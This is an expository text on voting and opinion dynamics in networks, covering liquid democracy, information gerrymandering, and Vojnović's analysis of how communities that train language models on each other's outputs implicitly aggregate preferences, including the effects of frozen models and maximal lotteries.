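The best-known theoretical criticism concerns votes between a right and a wrong option. In 2018 the computer scientists Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia showed that delegation can make a group less accurate even when people delegate only to neighbours who are more likely than themselves to be right. Suppose a hundred people are each right 60% of the time, and all of them know one expert who is right 67% of the time. If everyone votes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If everyone delegates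 to the expert, the group is right 67% of the time. Delegating looks sensible to each person, but when everyone does it, the group loses the independent judgements that made the majority reliable.

Kahng and his colleagues proved that no local delegation rule, meaning one that uses only information about each voter's own neighbourhood, can avoid such harm in all large networks and still give a real improvement in some. A central mechanism that limits how many votes one person collects can do both, under mild assumptions about the voters.

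Ioannis Caragiannis and Evi Micha extended the criticism of liquid democracy in 2019, showing that a group can sometimes do better when people delegate to someone less well informed. Paul Gölz, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia proposed that each voter name several acceptable delegates and that an algorithm choose among them to limit how many votes any one delegate holds. Daniel Halpern, Procaccia and others later defended liquid democracy. They showed that the harm requires an extreme concentration of votes, which more realistic patterns of random delegation are very unlikely to produce in a large group. They also found realistic patterns of this kind in six small experiments. Their result does not contradict the original theorem, which covers every possible network, because it covers only typical behaviour.

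Another safeguard, besides a limit on each person's votes, is to reduce a vote's weight each time it passes to another person. Salehi-Abari and colleagues describe a scheme by Boldi and others that does this. With a factor of 0.8, a vote passed on three times counts for about half. This reduces the influence of long delegation chains, but it also gives people who delegate less weight than people who vote directly.

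When voters have different values, concentrating votes in a few delegates causes no comparable loss of accuracy. Forty people who choose a delegate with the same preferences get the result they would have got by voting themselves. They can lose out if the delegate passes their votes to someone they would not have chosen, or shares their views on only some questions.

### Whether the count should correct for the network

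Conitzer (2012), in *Should social network structure be taken into account in elections?*, argues that an election organiser who knows the network should not give less weight to groups of friends who all agree. Such a group may seem to provide less evidence than the same number of strangers if friends influence one another's votes.

His argument assumes two options, one of which is objectively correct. The organiser picks the option that makes the observed votes most likely. When voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, this is the option with more votes. With a network, each voter contributes two factors to the probability of the observed votes:

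g(vote, correct answer) × h(vote, neighbours' votes)

The factor g represents the voter's tendency to be right, and h represents the pull of their neighbours. The organiser compares the probability of the votes if X is correct with their probability if Y is correct. All the h factors are the same in both cases, so they cancel. Only the g factors remain, and if these are the same for everyone, the organiser should just count the votes. Friends who agree may well have influenced one another, but in this model that influence is equally strong whether they are right or wrong.

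The conclusion depends on h being independent of the truth, and Conitzer treats it with caution. In *The Maximum Likelihood Approach to Voting on Social Networks*, he offers another model in which the network does matter. Each pair of neighbours has one conversation, which favours the correct option with probability p, and each person votes for the option favoured by most of their conversations. Neighbours' votes are related because they share a conversation.

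In one of his examples, sixteen people each have three neighbours. Eight of them form two separate groups of four in which everyone talks to everyone, and all eight vote for one option. The other eight form a single ring with extra links across it, and all vote for the other option. A simple count gives a tie. The first option is slightly more likely to be correct if p is 0.6, but the second is more likely if p is 0.9. A voter's position in the network therefore isn't enough to determine how much their vote should count, because that also depends on how reliable conversations are. Calculating the exact probabilities is computationally hard in large networks.

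Doucette, Tsang and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring True Voting Outcomes in Homophilic Social Networks*, change Conitzer's first model more directly. They assume that neighbours are more likely to agree on the truth than on a falsehood. The organiser then counts both votes and links between people who agree, and an option with a majority of each is the most likely winner. When the two counts conflict, the method estimates which is more likely to be right.

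In simulations, this method identified the correct option more often than majority voting did when many voters started out wrong and some had time to change their minds. The advantage reached about 15 percentage points in random networks and 37 in networks based on data from a Zambian tailor's workshop. The method was sometimes slightly worse than majority voting in other simulations, and it did poorly in hierarchies where well-connected people influenced others without hearing from them. The simulations assumed that voters were especially likely to correct a mistake when many of their neighbours were right, which favours the method.

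Organisers often don't know the network. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka (2015), in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, extend the conversation model to any number of options and ask which rules still find the true ranking as the electorate grows. If all conversations are equally noisy and nobody relies too heavily on one of them, both the Borda count and rules based on pairwise majorities, which rank a Condorcet winner first, find it. If some conversations are noisier than others, the pairwise-majority rules still work, but many scoring rules can fail.

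All four papers study votes meant to find a correct answer. Conitzer separates these from votes in which people want different things, and his case for one person, one vote applies only when there is a correct answer. *Modeling Spread of Preferences in Social Networks for Sampling-based Preference Aggregation* (2017) studies preferences instead, and suggests that networks and homophily play a critical role in votes on personal topics such as lifestyle. Even so, friends' preferences shouldn't count for less because they are similar, since ten neighbours who want a park want it as much as ten strangers do.

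### Changing minds before the vote

Votes can also change before anyone counts them. In *Minority Becomes Majority in Social Networks*, Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues (2014) study a process in which people choose between two options and then reconsider one at a time. A person switches if most of their neighbours prefer the other option, and keeps their current choice if the neighbours are evenly divided. The process ends when nobody wants to switch.

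This can overturn a majority. Suppose a central person is linked to four others, who have no links among themselves. The central person and one of the others prefer Y, and the remaining three prefer X, so X leads three to two. If the central person updates first, they see three votes for X and one for Y and switch to X, and the last supporter of Y follows. If one of the X supporters updates first, they see only the central person and switch to Y. The central person's neighbours are then evenly divided, so the central person stays with Y, and the two remaining X supporters switch to Y when they update. The option everyone ends up with therefore depends on who updates first.

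Auletta and colleagues prove that in almost every network, some starting arrangement of preferences allows the initial majority to lose its majority. The exceptions are networks with no links and those in which everyone, or very nearly everyone, is linked to everyone else. A campaigner who can choose the arrangement and the order of updates needs at most two well-chosen switches, after which the majority is lost whatever order people update in.

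The campaigner's task is harder than the theorem suggests. Auletta and colleagues' method starts with a minority of almost half the population. Deciding whether a minority smaller than a quarter can succeed is computationally hard in general. *Reasoning about Consensus when Opinions Diffuse through Majority Dynamics* likewise reports that, in any network, some group of half the people can eliminate the opposing opinion, while the power of smaller groups depends on the network. Earlier work that Auletta and colleagues cite found that a majority scattered at random usually wins everyone over in well-connected networks called expanders. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in a network, but majorities may seldom lose this way by chance.

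### Information gerrymandering

In electoral gerrymandering, a party draws districts so that its opponents waste votes on seats they win easily or lose narrowly. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) show in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* that a network can waste a party's influence in a similar way. They recruited 2,520 people online for a voting game. Each game had 24 places, divided equally between two parties. For four minutes, players could change their voting intention while watching a poll of the players they were linked to. A player earned 2 units if their own party finished with more than 60% of the vote, 0.5 if the other party did, and nothing in a deadlock. Players therefore had a reason to vote for the other party if their own was going to lose.

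Suppose every poll shows six players and every player appears in six polls. The 24 polls then have 144 places, and each party fills 72. The yellow party can hold a four-to-two majority in 18 polls. The purple party then has a majority in only six polls, where it fills all six places, more than it needs for a majority. If all twelve yellow players see polls with yellow majorities, six of the twelve purple players do too.

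This arrangement matches the measure Stewart and colleagues use to predict the result, the "influence gap" between the two parties' average scores. Each player's score is the share of the poll held by the player's own party if that is at least half, and otherwise minus the share held by the other party. Yellow players average ⅔ and purple players average ⅙, so the gap is 0.5, the same as in the main experiment.

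| Condition | Favoured party's average vote | Games in which either party won |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | none favoured | 55% |
| One party favoured by the network | 57% | 45% |
| One party favoured by six bots | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties see mostly their own side | none favoured | 15% |
| Both parties use bots | none favoured | 0% |

The party favoured by the network's arrangement also won more often than its rival. The bots, which supported one party whatever the polls showed, gave that party a smaller advantage in votes and no statistically significant advantage in games won. When both parties tried the same tactic, neither gained and the games usually ended in deadlock, which left everyone with nothing.

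This bias arises because players respond mainly to which side is ahead in their polls. Once a side has a clear majority in someone's poll, additional supporters there add little, and they would have more effect in a close poll. If players instead repeatedly averaged the positions of the six people in their polls, giving each equal weight, all players would have equal influence and the average position would stay at 50%. A network that gives everyone equal influence under averaging can therefore still give people unequal power when they follow majorities.

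Larger networks can produce larger distortions. In simulations based on the players' behaviour, a party with a favourable network could win a majority of votes against a party twice its size. Stewart and colleagues also found significant influence gaps in real networks. Records of who co-sponsored bills showed gaps between governing and other parties in six of eight European legislative chambers, and American online political discussions showed gaps between Democrats and Republicans. Many of these gaps were as large as those that shifted votes by more than ten percentage points in the game. But co-sponsoring a bill is only a rough sign of influence, and legislators have reasons for their votes that the players lacked. The experiment is good evidence that network structure can bias a vote among people who want to agree, but the measurements do not show how often this bias has changed a real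 decision.

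## When each community aligns its own model and watches the others

When communities keep separate models, each one trains its model on its own preferences, looks at the models around it and trains again. Nobody votes or combines the communities' preferences, but Vojnović asks which voting rule the process amounts to. His answer depends on what a community compares its model's responses with and what it penalises the model for moving away from. In some versions, all the models end up giving the same response, and each community's weight in choosing it depends only on the attention weights and the temperatures.

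### One round of training

Vojnović considers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. Community i's model is a distribution qᵢ over the list. Its preferences are a table of probabilities Pᵢ(y, y′), the chance that its members prefer y to y′. Comparisons show only how good one response is relative to another, so the community also needs a distribution of rival responses, which Vojnović calls the challenger. The score of y is its chance of beating a response drawn from the challenger:

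score(y) = Σ challenger(y′) × Pᵢ(y, y′)

with the sum running over all rivals y′. The community then trains its model to maximise

average score under q − βᵢ × KL(q ‖ reference)

This is the objective of ordinary preference training with the score in place of the reward, so the best model has the same form as before:

new qᵢ(y) = reference(y) × e^(score(y)/βᵢ) ÷ total

where dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. Each round stands for a complete run of local training. All the communities train at the same time, publish their models and begin again.

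The reference and the challenger can each be fixed or averaged. A fixed reference might be an earlier version of the model that the community has approved, and a fixed challenger might be a stored set of responses. If either is averaged, the community recalculates it every round from the models it currently observes, including its own, using its attention weights.

The challenger is an ordinary average of the models' probabilities, while the reference is their geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two equally weighted models give the first of two responses probabilities of 50% and 99%, the ordinary average is 74.5% and the rescaled geometric mean is 91%. Vojnović derives both from a single objective, in which a community compares its responses with each neighbour's and incurs a separate penalty for departing from each neighbour's model. If any observed model gives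 a response zero probability, the reference does too. The theory therefore assumes that every model initially gives every response a nonzero probability.

These choices give four cases:

| | Fixed challenger | Averaged challenger |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed reference** | Each community trains alone | Neighbours affect one another, but their models settle in different places |
| **Averaged reference** | All models concentrate on the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards | Averaged over rounds, the models approximate a maximal lottery of the weighted comparisons |

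When both are fixed, each model reaches its final state after one round and the network has no effect. Using an averaged reference resembles existing methods such as ensemble distillation, in which a server trains its model to match an average of its clients' outputs.

### How an averaged reference adds up rewards

Suppose that each community averages the models it observes to form its reference, but scores responses by a standard that never changes, such as its own reward model. Taking logarithms of the update gives

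new log qᵢ(y) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log qⱼ(y) + rᵢ(y)/βᵢ + constant

where the constant is the same for every response. The first term on the right is the repeated averaging of opinion dynamics, applied to log-probabilities. The second term is new, because each community adds its own preferences again every round.

Averaging leaves the influence-weighted average unchanged, so that average moves only because of the added rewards. Apart from the constants, it grows in each round by

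R(y) = Σᵢ (sᵢ/βᵢ) rᵢ(y)

and after t rounds it has grown by t times R(y). Averaging also stops the communities from drifting apart indefinitely, so their log-probabilities come to differ by fixed amounts. The growing term eventually outweighs these differences, and every model puts nearly all its probability on the response with the highest R. A community's effective weight is therefore its influence divided by its temperature, sᵢ/βᵢ. The models that the communities started with affect the final result only if two responses tie.

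Vojnović's main example uses the network of one central and two outer communities, with equal temperatures. The centre strongly prefers X, and the outer communities mildly prefer Y:

| | Influence | Reward for X | Reward for Y | Reward for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | ¼ | 6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Each outer community | ⅜ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum | | **1.5** | 0.75 | 0.45 |

X wins, although the centre has the least influence and both other communities prefer Y. The change of mind takes a few rounds. With temperatures of 1 and models that start with equal probabilities, the log-odds of X against Y (the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities) develop as follows:

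| Round | Centre | Each outer community | Influence-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | −1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 7.80 | −0.60 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 8.76 | 0.08 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 10.31 | 1.56 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 14.06 | 5.31 | 7.50 |

The outer communities' models favour Y for two rounds, lean very slightly towards X in the third, and by the tenth favour X by about 200 to one, even though their members' preferences have not changed. Each model still adds a small push towards Y every round, but its reference now contains the centre's much larger push towards X.

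The centre could lose this advantage by training more cautiously. Doubling its temperature to 2 halves its weight and brings X down to 0.75, level with Y. At any higher temperature, all three models concentrate on Y.

The same formula limits what numbers can achieve. For a hub and its spokes, X beats Y if

a × (hub's preference for X ÷ its temperature) + b × (spokes' average preference for X ÷ temperature) > 0

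where a is the attention that each spoke gives the hub, b is the attention that the hub gives the spokes in total, and a preference for Y counts as negative. The spokes enter as an average, so a thousand like-minded spokes carry no more weight against the hub than ten do. They can gain weight by getting more of the hub's attention or by training at a lower temperature.

### A test on three language models

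The theorem assumes that each community finds the best possible model for each prompt separately. A real language model only approximates the best solution, and training it on one prompt also changes its behaviour on others. Vojnović used three copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, arranged as a hub and two spokes, to test whether the result still holds under these conditions.

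The data came from HelpSteer2, in which people rated two responses to each prompt on several qualities. The hub's reward was the rating for helpfulness, and the spokes' rewards were the ratings for complexity and verbosity. Vojnović rescaled each set of ratings to the same average and spread. In each of 25 rounds, each model made one pass over 400 prompts. Its reference was the geometric mean of the models it observed.

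He ran the experiment in two configurations. Both gave the hub most of the weight, but in different ways:

| | Temperature favours the hub | Attention favours the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Influence (hub, spoke, spoke) | 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Temperature | 0.25, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Effective weight | 1, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Prompts where weighting changes the prediction | 220 | 234 |
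| Share of these that followed the weighted prediction | 94% | 93% |
| Correlation between predicted and measured speed | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The shares in the table describe the collective model, which is the influence-weighted geometric mean of the three models. At the start it favoured the predicted response on fewer than half of these prompts, but by round five it did so on more than half. The theorem also predicts that log-odds grow in a straight line, and faster on prompts where the weighted sums are further apart. A straight line fitted to each prompt's log-odds accounted for a median of 85% of the variation across prompts.

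The 94% and 93% are not a very exact test of the formula. The spokes have equal weights in both configurations, so weighting can change the prediction only where the hub disagrees with the spokes' combined preference. On all of those prompts, the formula predicts the hub's favourite, so any rule that gave the hub a large enough weight would make the same predictions. The first configuration still shows that temperature matters, because influence alone would have predicted the spokes' choice on all 220 prompts. The speeds test the exact weights more closely, but they fit the formula less well. Measured speeds fell into two clusters according to which response was ahead, and depended less on how far ahead it was.

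Vojnović measured only the balance between two existing responses, on the same prompts he used for training. The models never had to write an answer, and their probability of producing either response fell during training because the objective rewarded only the difference between the two. When he trained the models directly on comparisons, as Jiang's peer-to-peer participants do, the result followed the weighted sum no better than an unweighted one. The usual loss for direct training has no finite optimum, so each model's own preference keeps getting stronger. The weighting formula therefore shouldn't be taken to describe every kind of preference training in which models observe one another.

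### Holding on to a reference of one's own

A community can also mix its own fixed reference, with weight k, and the average, with weight 1 − k. Vojnović proves that the models then converge with some probability left on every response, so the influence-weighted log-odds between two responses no longer grow without limit. If the fixed references give the two responses equal probability, these log-odds converge to the difference in R divided by k.

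In the three-community example, this can protect the outer communities. Suppose all the temperatures are 1 and every fixed reference gives the responses equal probability. If each community keeps half of its own reference, the influence-weighted average favours X, with log-odds of 1.5, but the outer communities' models still divide their probability between Y and X 61% to 39%. X becomes more likely than Y in those models only when the share each community keeps falls below 37.5%. If each keeps a tenth, X gets 99.5% of the probability divided between the two.

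If communities keep their whole reference and average only the challenger, their neighbours' models affect them only by setting what a response must currently beat to score well. In the example, with temperatures of 1 and equal starting probabilities, the centre ends with about 45% on X, while each outer community ends with about 37% on Y and 30% on X. Because scores lie between zero and one, a response's probability cannot fall below e^(−1/β) times its reference probability, or 37% of it at temperature β = 1.

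Each community weighs the models it observes by its own attention weights. Nothing produces a set of weights shared by all communities, so influence across the whole network doesn't appear in these results. If there are only two possible responses, the neighbours have no effect, because any change in the challenger changes both scores equally. With three or more responses, the models settle into one predictable state if every temperature is above ½. At lower temperatures, they may have several end states or never settle. For example, a model whose community prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X can keep shifting its probability to whichever response beats its current most probable one.

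### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats. In symbols, p is a maximal lottery if, for every other distribution q,

chance that a response drawn from p is preferred to one drawn from q ≥ ½

If one response beats every other by majority, the only maximal lottery gives it all the probability. Halpern and colleagues note that, in general, finding a maximal lottery is equivalent to finding the best strategy in a two-player game, which a computer can do by linear programming.

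The lottery mixes responses when majorities form a cycle. Suppose X beats Y by 60% to 40%, while Y beats Z and Z beats X by 55% to 45%. The maximal lottery gives Z a probability of ½, and X and Y ¼ each. With three responses in a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Z gets the most because it beats X, the response with the largest win.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose this rule as the target for training a single model on a population's comparisons. In their example, as in the earlier one, three voters rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Ordinary preference training follows the Borda count and so picks b, while a maximal lottery always chooses a, the majority's first choice. If c were removed, the Borda count would pick a too, even though nobody's preference between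 a and b had changed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this sensitivity to irrelevant options as a defect. They prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to beat its own current responses, leads towards a maximal lottery instead.

The main objection to such a rule is that a majority with mild preferences can outvote a minority that cares much more, if everyone states their preference with equal certainty. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat majority rule as a requirement, so they count this in the rule's favour. They also assume an electorate given in advance, in which each person counts once. In Vojnović's networks, nobody chooses maximal lotteries as a target or decides how much each community should count.

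### When the models are also one another's competition

If both the reference and the challenger are averages, a response scores well by beating what the observed models currently produce. Strong preferences then have a limited effect, since a response cannot win more than 100% of its comparisons. Effective weights are still influence divided by temperature, but they now apply to comparison probabilities:

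P̄(y, y′) = Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ(y, y′)

where wᵢ is community i's effective weight as a share of the total.

In the example, a reward gap of 6 means that the centre prefers X to Y in 99.8% of comparisons. This is almost 0.5 above an even split, which gives about 0.125 in favour of X when multiplied by the centre's influence of ¼. The outer communities prefer Y in 73% of comparisons, or 0.23 above an even split, and their combined influence of ¾ gives 0.17 in favour of Y. Y therefore beats X in about 55% of the weighted comparisons, and it also beats Z. With the same preferences and network, the cardinal rule selects X and the ordinal rule selects Y. The ordinal rule still partly reflects the strength of preferences, because it counts how often each community prefers a response. If the outer communities preferred Y in fewer than about two thirds of comparisons, X would win under the ordinal rule too.

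The cardinal result depends on how the communities express their preferences as well as on the challenger staying fixed. The example uses raw rewards, which Vojnović's theorem allows. If the communities instead scored each response by how often it beats a fixed, even mixture of X, Y and Z, the centre would contribute 0.13 towards X, the outer communities would contribute 0.18 towards Y, and Y would win.

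Vojnović's general result for the ordinal case is that, if the communities' models are similar, the collective model averaged over many rounds is an approximate maximal lottery of P̄. The collective model again changes only through the weighted scores, and each round it shifts probability towards responses that do well against the current competition. This is a well-known way of learning to play a repeated game, and in the long run no single response would have done much better against the competition than the collective model did. When the communities' models are similar, the competition is close to the collective model itself, and the collective model wins exactly half the time against itself. No response can therefore beat the average over rounds much more than half the time, which makes that average an approximate maximal lottery.

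The chance of beating any alternative can fall short of ½ by at most

M/(ηT) + η/8 + disagreement

where T is the number of rounds, η is the sum of the effective weights, and M depends on the starting models (ln 3, about 1.1, for three equally likely responses). The last term measures how far the challengers differ from the collective model. Longer training shrinks the first term and higher temperatures shrink the second, which is 0.125 when all temperatures are 1.

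The disagreement term makes the guarantee weak when communities have different preferences. A shortfall of ½ would guarantee nothing, and in the three-community example Vojnović's bound allows the disagreement term to reach 0.56 in the long run, even at a temperature of 15. In his simulation at that temperature, the models stayed close enough together to keep the term to about 0.1 at most. The theory identifies the rule correctly in principle, but it cannot prove that the approximation is good in this example.

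The average over rounds can also be very different from any model the communities have. In another of Vojnović's examples, the weighted preferences form a cycle, and the collective model never settles. Even after almost 200,000 rounds, the probability of each response still swings between nearly zero and nearly one. The average over all the rounds is almost exactly the maximal lottery, at 29.5%, 27.3% and 43.2%. To answer users according to that lottery, someone would have to save the collective model from every round and choose one at random for each answer. Using the latest model when training stops could give almost any result.

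Cycles can arise even if each community ranks the responses consistently. Suppose three equally weighted communities give X, Y and Z rewards of (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Averaged across the communities, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each in 53% of comparisons. If one response beats all the others in the weighted comparisons, as Y does in the main example, the models converge on it from any starting point close enough. Vojnović's simulation of that example ended at Y, but he hasn't proved that models starting with equal probabilities must end there.

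*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had already analysed a special case in which several competing models have the same preferences. In the update it studies, each model's reference is the equally weighted geometric mean of the other models. Wu and colleagues prove that the average over T rounds approaches an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Shared preferences are a natural assumption when the competitors are earlier versions of one model, but they leave no conflict over whose values prevail. Wu and colleagues also propose a version for preferences from different sources, which did well in their tests but has no formal guarantee. Vojnović's result extends the guarantee to different preferences and unequal attention, but its guarantee includes the disagreement term.

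### Gaining weight without changing anyone's mind

Under the cardinal rule, a community can increase its weight by multiplying its rewards. Suppose each outer community doubles its rewards. Y's weighted sum rises from 0.75 to 1.5, which ties with X. If the models started with equal probabilities, the centre's model would then settle on X and the outer communities' models would mostly favour Y. With any larger multiple, all three models would choose Y. Other communities may not notice the change, because the communities share only their models. It could also happen by accident, since each community fits its own reward model and may scale it differently.

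Standardising the rewards, as Vojnović did in his experiment, removes accidental differences in scale, but it also makes a community that barely cares about the choice count as much as one that cares a great deal. Someone would also have to check that communities had standardised their rewards, which is difficult if the reward models stay private.

A community gains much less by exaggerating under the ordinal rule. The centre already prefers X in 99.8% of comparisons, so multiplying its rewards by a thousand would add almost nothing to its contribution of 0.125. The outer communities could gain more. Doubling their rewards would raise their preference for Y from 73% to 88% of comparisons and their contribution from 0.17 to 0.29, but their contribution could never exceed 0.375.

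The ordinal rule gives no such protection against a change in temperature, which affects a community's weight under both rules. If the centre lowered its temperature from 1 to 0.7, its contribution would rise to about 0.18, enough for X to beat Y in the weighted comparisons. Communities do not share their temperatures, so this too could go unnoticed. Under the cardinal rule, halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the rewards, so a limit on reward scales would help little unless the communities also agreed on temperatures.

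If a community's reward model is wrong because of bad data or deliberate manipulation, the error also enters the weighted sum in proportion to that community's influence. In a network of a thousand equally influential communities with temperatures of 1, an error of 10 in one community's reward shifts the sum by 0.01. If the community is instead a hub that gives its spokes as much attention in total as each spoke gives it, the same error shifts the sum by 5, however many spokes there are. These weights assume that influence circulates through the whole network and that every community keeps updating. The second assumption matters because a participant that never changes can stop the others from concentrating on one response.

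## Participants that never change their position

A hub that ignores its spokes never changes its position and ends up with all the influence. Researchers who study opinions call such a participant a stubborn agent. In model training, it is a frozen participant, which others learn from but which never updates. These are common in model training because a released model stays the same however many people train their own models on its outputs.

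### One frozen participant, then two

Suppose the centre of the three-community network never leaves position 1. The outer communities start at 0 and still give the centre 0.2 of their attention. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so they move to 0.2, then 0.36, and reach 0.89 after ten rounds. If they gave the centre only 0.01 of their attention, they would still approach 1, but the gap would take 69 rounds to halve. In plain averaging, the amount of attention given to a single participant that never moves affects only how quickly the others approach its position.

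Consensus is impossible if two participants are stubborn, meaning they never change their positions, and those positions differ. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2013) studies a version in which people meet in random pairs and ordinary members move part of the way towards whoever they have just met. Their opinions never settle, because each new meeting can pull them back the other way. However, each ordinary member's average opinion over time does settle, at a weighted average of the stubborn participants' positions.

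Each frozen participant's weight is the probability that a random walk starting at the member in question reaches that participant before any other frozen one. At each step, the walk chooses the next participant with a probability equal to the attention weight the current participant gives them. If everyone instead updates at once with constant attention weights, as in DeGroot's model, the positions themselves settle at these averages.

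Five people, called L, A, B, C and R, stand in a line. L's opinion is fixed at 0 and R's is fixed at 1. The other three listen only to the people on either side of them.

| Attention given by A, B and C | A ends at | B ends at | C ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half to each side | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Two thirds to the left, one third to the right | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

In the second row, the final positions must satisfy A = B/3, B = 2A/3 + C/3 and C = 2B/3 + 1/3. Although C is next to R, C ends slightly closer to L's position than to R's, because a walk that starts at C tends to drift left. In both rows, the starting positions of A, B and C don't affect the result, so L and R, who don't listen to anyone, share all the effective weight.

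### Keeping part of a starting view

Most people are neither completely stubborn nor completely open. In the 1990s Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a model in which each participant averages the positions around them but also keeps returning to their own starting view:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − θᵢ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + θᵢxᵢ(0)

Here θᵢ is the share that participant i keeps. At θᵢ = 0 they follow DeGroot's model, and at θᵢ = 1 they never move. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the final positions for a strongly connected network with some stubbornness in it:

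x(∞) = Vx(0), where V = (I − (I − Θ)A)⁻¹Θ

I is the identity matrix, and Θ is the diagonal matrix of the shares θᵢ. Each row of V sums to one and gives the weight of each starting view in one participant's final position. According to *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016), the model is equivalent to one in which each starting view is a leader whose position never changes. The random walk therefore applies here too, if it stops with probability θᵢ at each visit to participant i.

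The table applies the formula to the three communities with their usual attention weights. The centre starts at 1 and the outer communities at 0, so the last column is also the centre's effective weight in the average outcome.

| Share kept by the centre | Share kept by each outer community | Centre ends at | Outer communities end at | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
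| 50% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The centre's influence under repeated averaging is ¼ in every row. When everyone keeps only a small share, the participants end up nearly agreeing, and each starting view has a weight proportional to sᵢθᵢ, influence multiplied by stubbornness. A centre that keeps five times as large a share as the others then gets 1.25/(1.25 + 0.75), or 62.5%, of the weight, close to the second row. A stubborn participant can therefore outweigh others who receive more attention.

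*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that experiments have validated Friedkin and Johnsen's model in small and medium-sized groups. Most models of opinion change lack such validation. The tutorial also allows the view that people return to to differ from the one they start with, since it might come from the media. Preference training has a close equivalent, in which a community mixes its own fixed reference with the average of its neighbours' models. The log-probabilities then follow Friedkin and Johnsen's formula, with the community's rewards added every round.

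### Communities that stop listening

Disagreement can also last even if no one is stubborn, when people ignore opinions too far from their own. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) describes a family of "bounded confidence" models, in which people interact only with others whose opinions are close enough to theirs. In the version Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, everyone moves each round to the plain average of all positions within a fixed distance of their own.

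Suppose five communities start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and each listens only to those within a threshold of 0.25 from its own position. The communities at 0.4 and 0.7 are too far apart to hear each other, so after two rounds three communities settle at 0.2 and the other two at 0.8. If the threshold is 0.35, all five meet at about 0.43 after five rounds. *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025) describes the same pattern in a related model where people meet in pairs, with a high threshold leading to consensus and a low one to fragmentation.

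Each community's influence in such a network can change over time, because the attention weights change as the positions do. With the lower limit, the three communities at 0.2 are a majority but have no influence on the other two. With the higher limit, the outcome depends on the communities at 0.4 and 0.7, which are at first the only link between the two sides. Vojnović's theory assumes constant attention weights, so it does not cover communities that stop watching models they find too different from their own.

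### Training next to a model that never changes

In preference training, a lone frozen participant no longer wins automatically, because the others add their own preferences every round. Vojnović solves the case in which each updating community uses the average of the models it observes as its reference and scores responses by a fixed standard. If a chain of attention leads from every updating community to a frozen one, the model of community i settles at

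log qᵢ(y) = Σₖ hᵢₖ log qₖ(y) + Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ/βⱼ) rⱼ(y) + constant

The first sum covers the frozen participants, and hᵢₖ is the chance that a walk from i stops at k. The second sum covers the updating communities, and zᵢⱼ is the average number of times that walk visits j before it stops, counting the start. Every response keeps some probability. The updating communities' initial models have no effect.

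Vojnović's example uses the three communities again, but the centre is now a finished model that the outer two learn from. The centre prefers X to Y with log-odds of 6, and each outer community prefers Y by a reward gap of 1. At a temperature of 1, the log-odds of X against Y in an outer model change each round according to

new log-odds = 0.8 × old log-odds + 0.2 × 6 − 1

They stop changing when they reach 1. The formula gives the same answer. A walk that has a 0.2 probability of leaving for the centre at each step spends five steps at the outer community on average, so the community's own preference counts five times, and 6 − 5 = 1. Each outer model ends with 71% of its probability on X, the centre's favourite, and 26% on Y, the outer community's favourite.

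The outer communities could reverse this by giving the centre less attention. At 0.1 instead of 0.2, their own preference would count ten times and Y would get 97%. The two responses tie when the attention is one sixth. So, unlike in plain averaging, attention to a frozen model affects both where the others end up and how quickly they get there. Halving the outer communities' temperature would have the same effect as halving their attention.

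A frozen centre has less effect here than one that keeps training. When all three communities updated, every model ended up giving X all the probability, because the centre added its strong preference again in each round. A frozen centre's log-odds stay at 6, which the outer communities' repeated small preferences can largely offset. Freezing the centre does not guarantee an even spread, because the communities' own preferences count more as attention to the frozen model shrinks, and the probability left on other responses can become tiny.

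If the two outer communities observed each other instead of themselves, each would count its own preference 2.8 times and the other's 2.2 times. They would then share a compromise without the centre observing either of them.

Influence can also pass down a chain of models, each trained from the previous one with that model as its only reference. The original model's log-odds reach every later model in full, and each community adds its own preference once, so the tenth community has no more weight in its own model than each of the nine before it. Vojnović points out that no single set of weights describes such a network, because each model's weights depend on the paths that lead to it.

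These results need a fixed standard for scoring responses. If the rival responses also come from the observed models, a frozen participant may not determine the outcome. In one of Vojnović's examples, two communities with opposite cyclic preferences give each other 97% of their attention and a frozen model 3%. A numerical search found at least seven possible end states, and different starting models led to different ones.

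### What later models inherit

Vojnović's examples of frozen participants include saved checkpoints, pools of annotators whose labels do not change, and large models whose outputs are used to train other models (distillation). An annotator pool keeps pulling models towards the judgements its members made when they labelled the data, even if they have since changed their minds.

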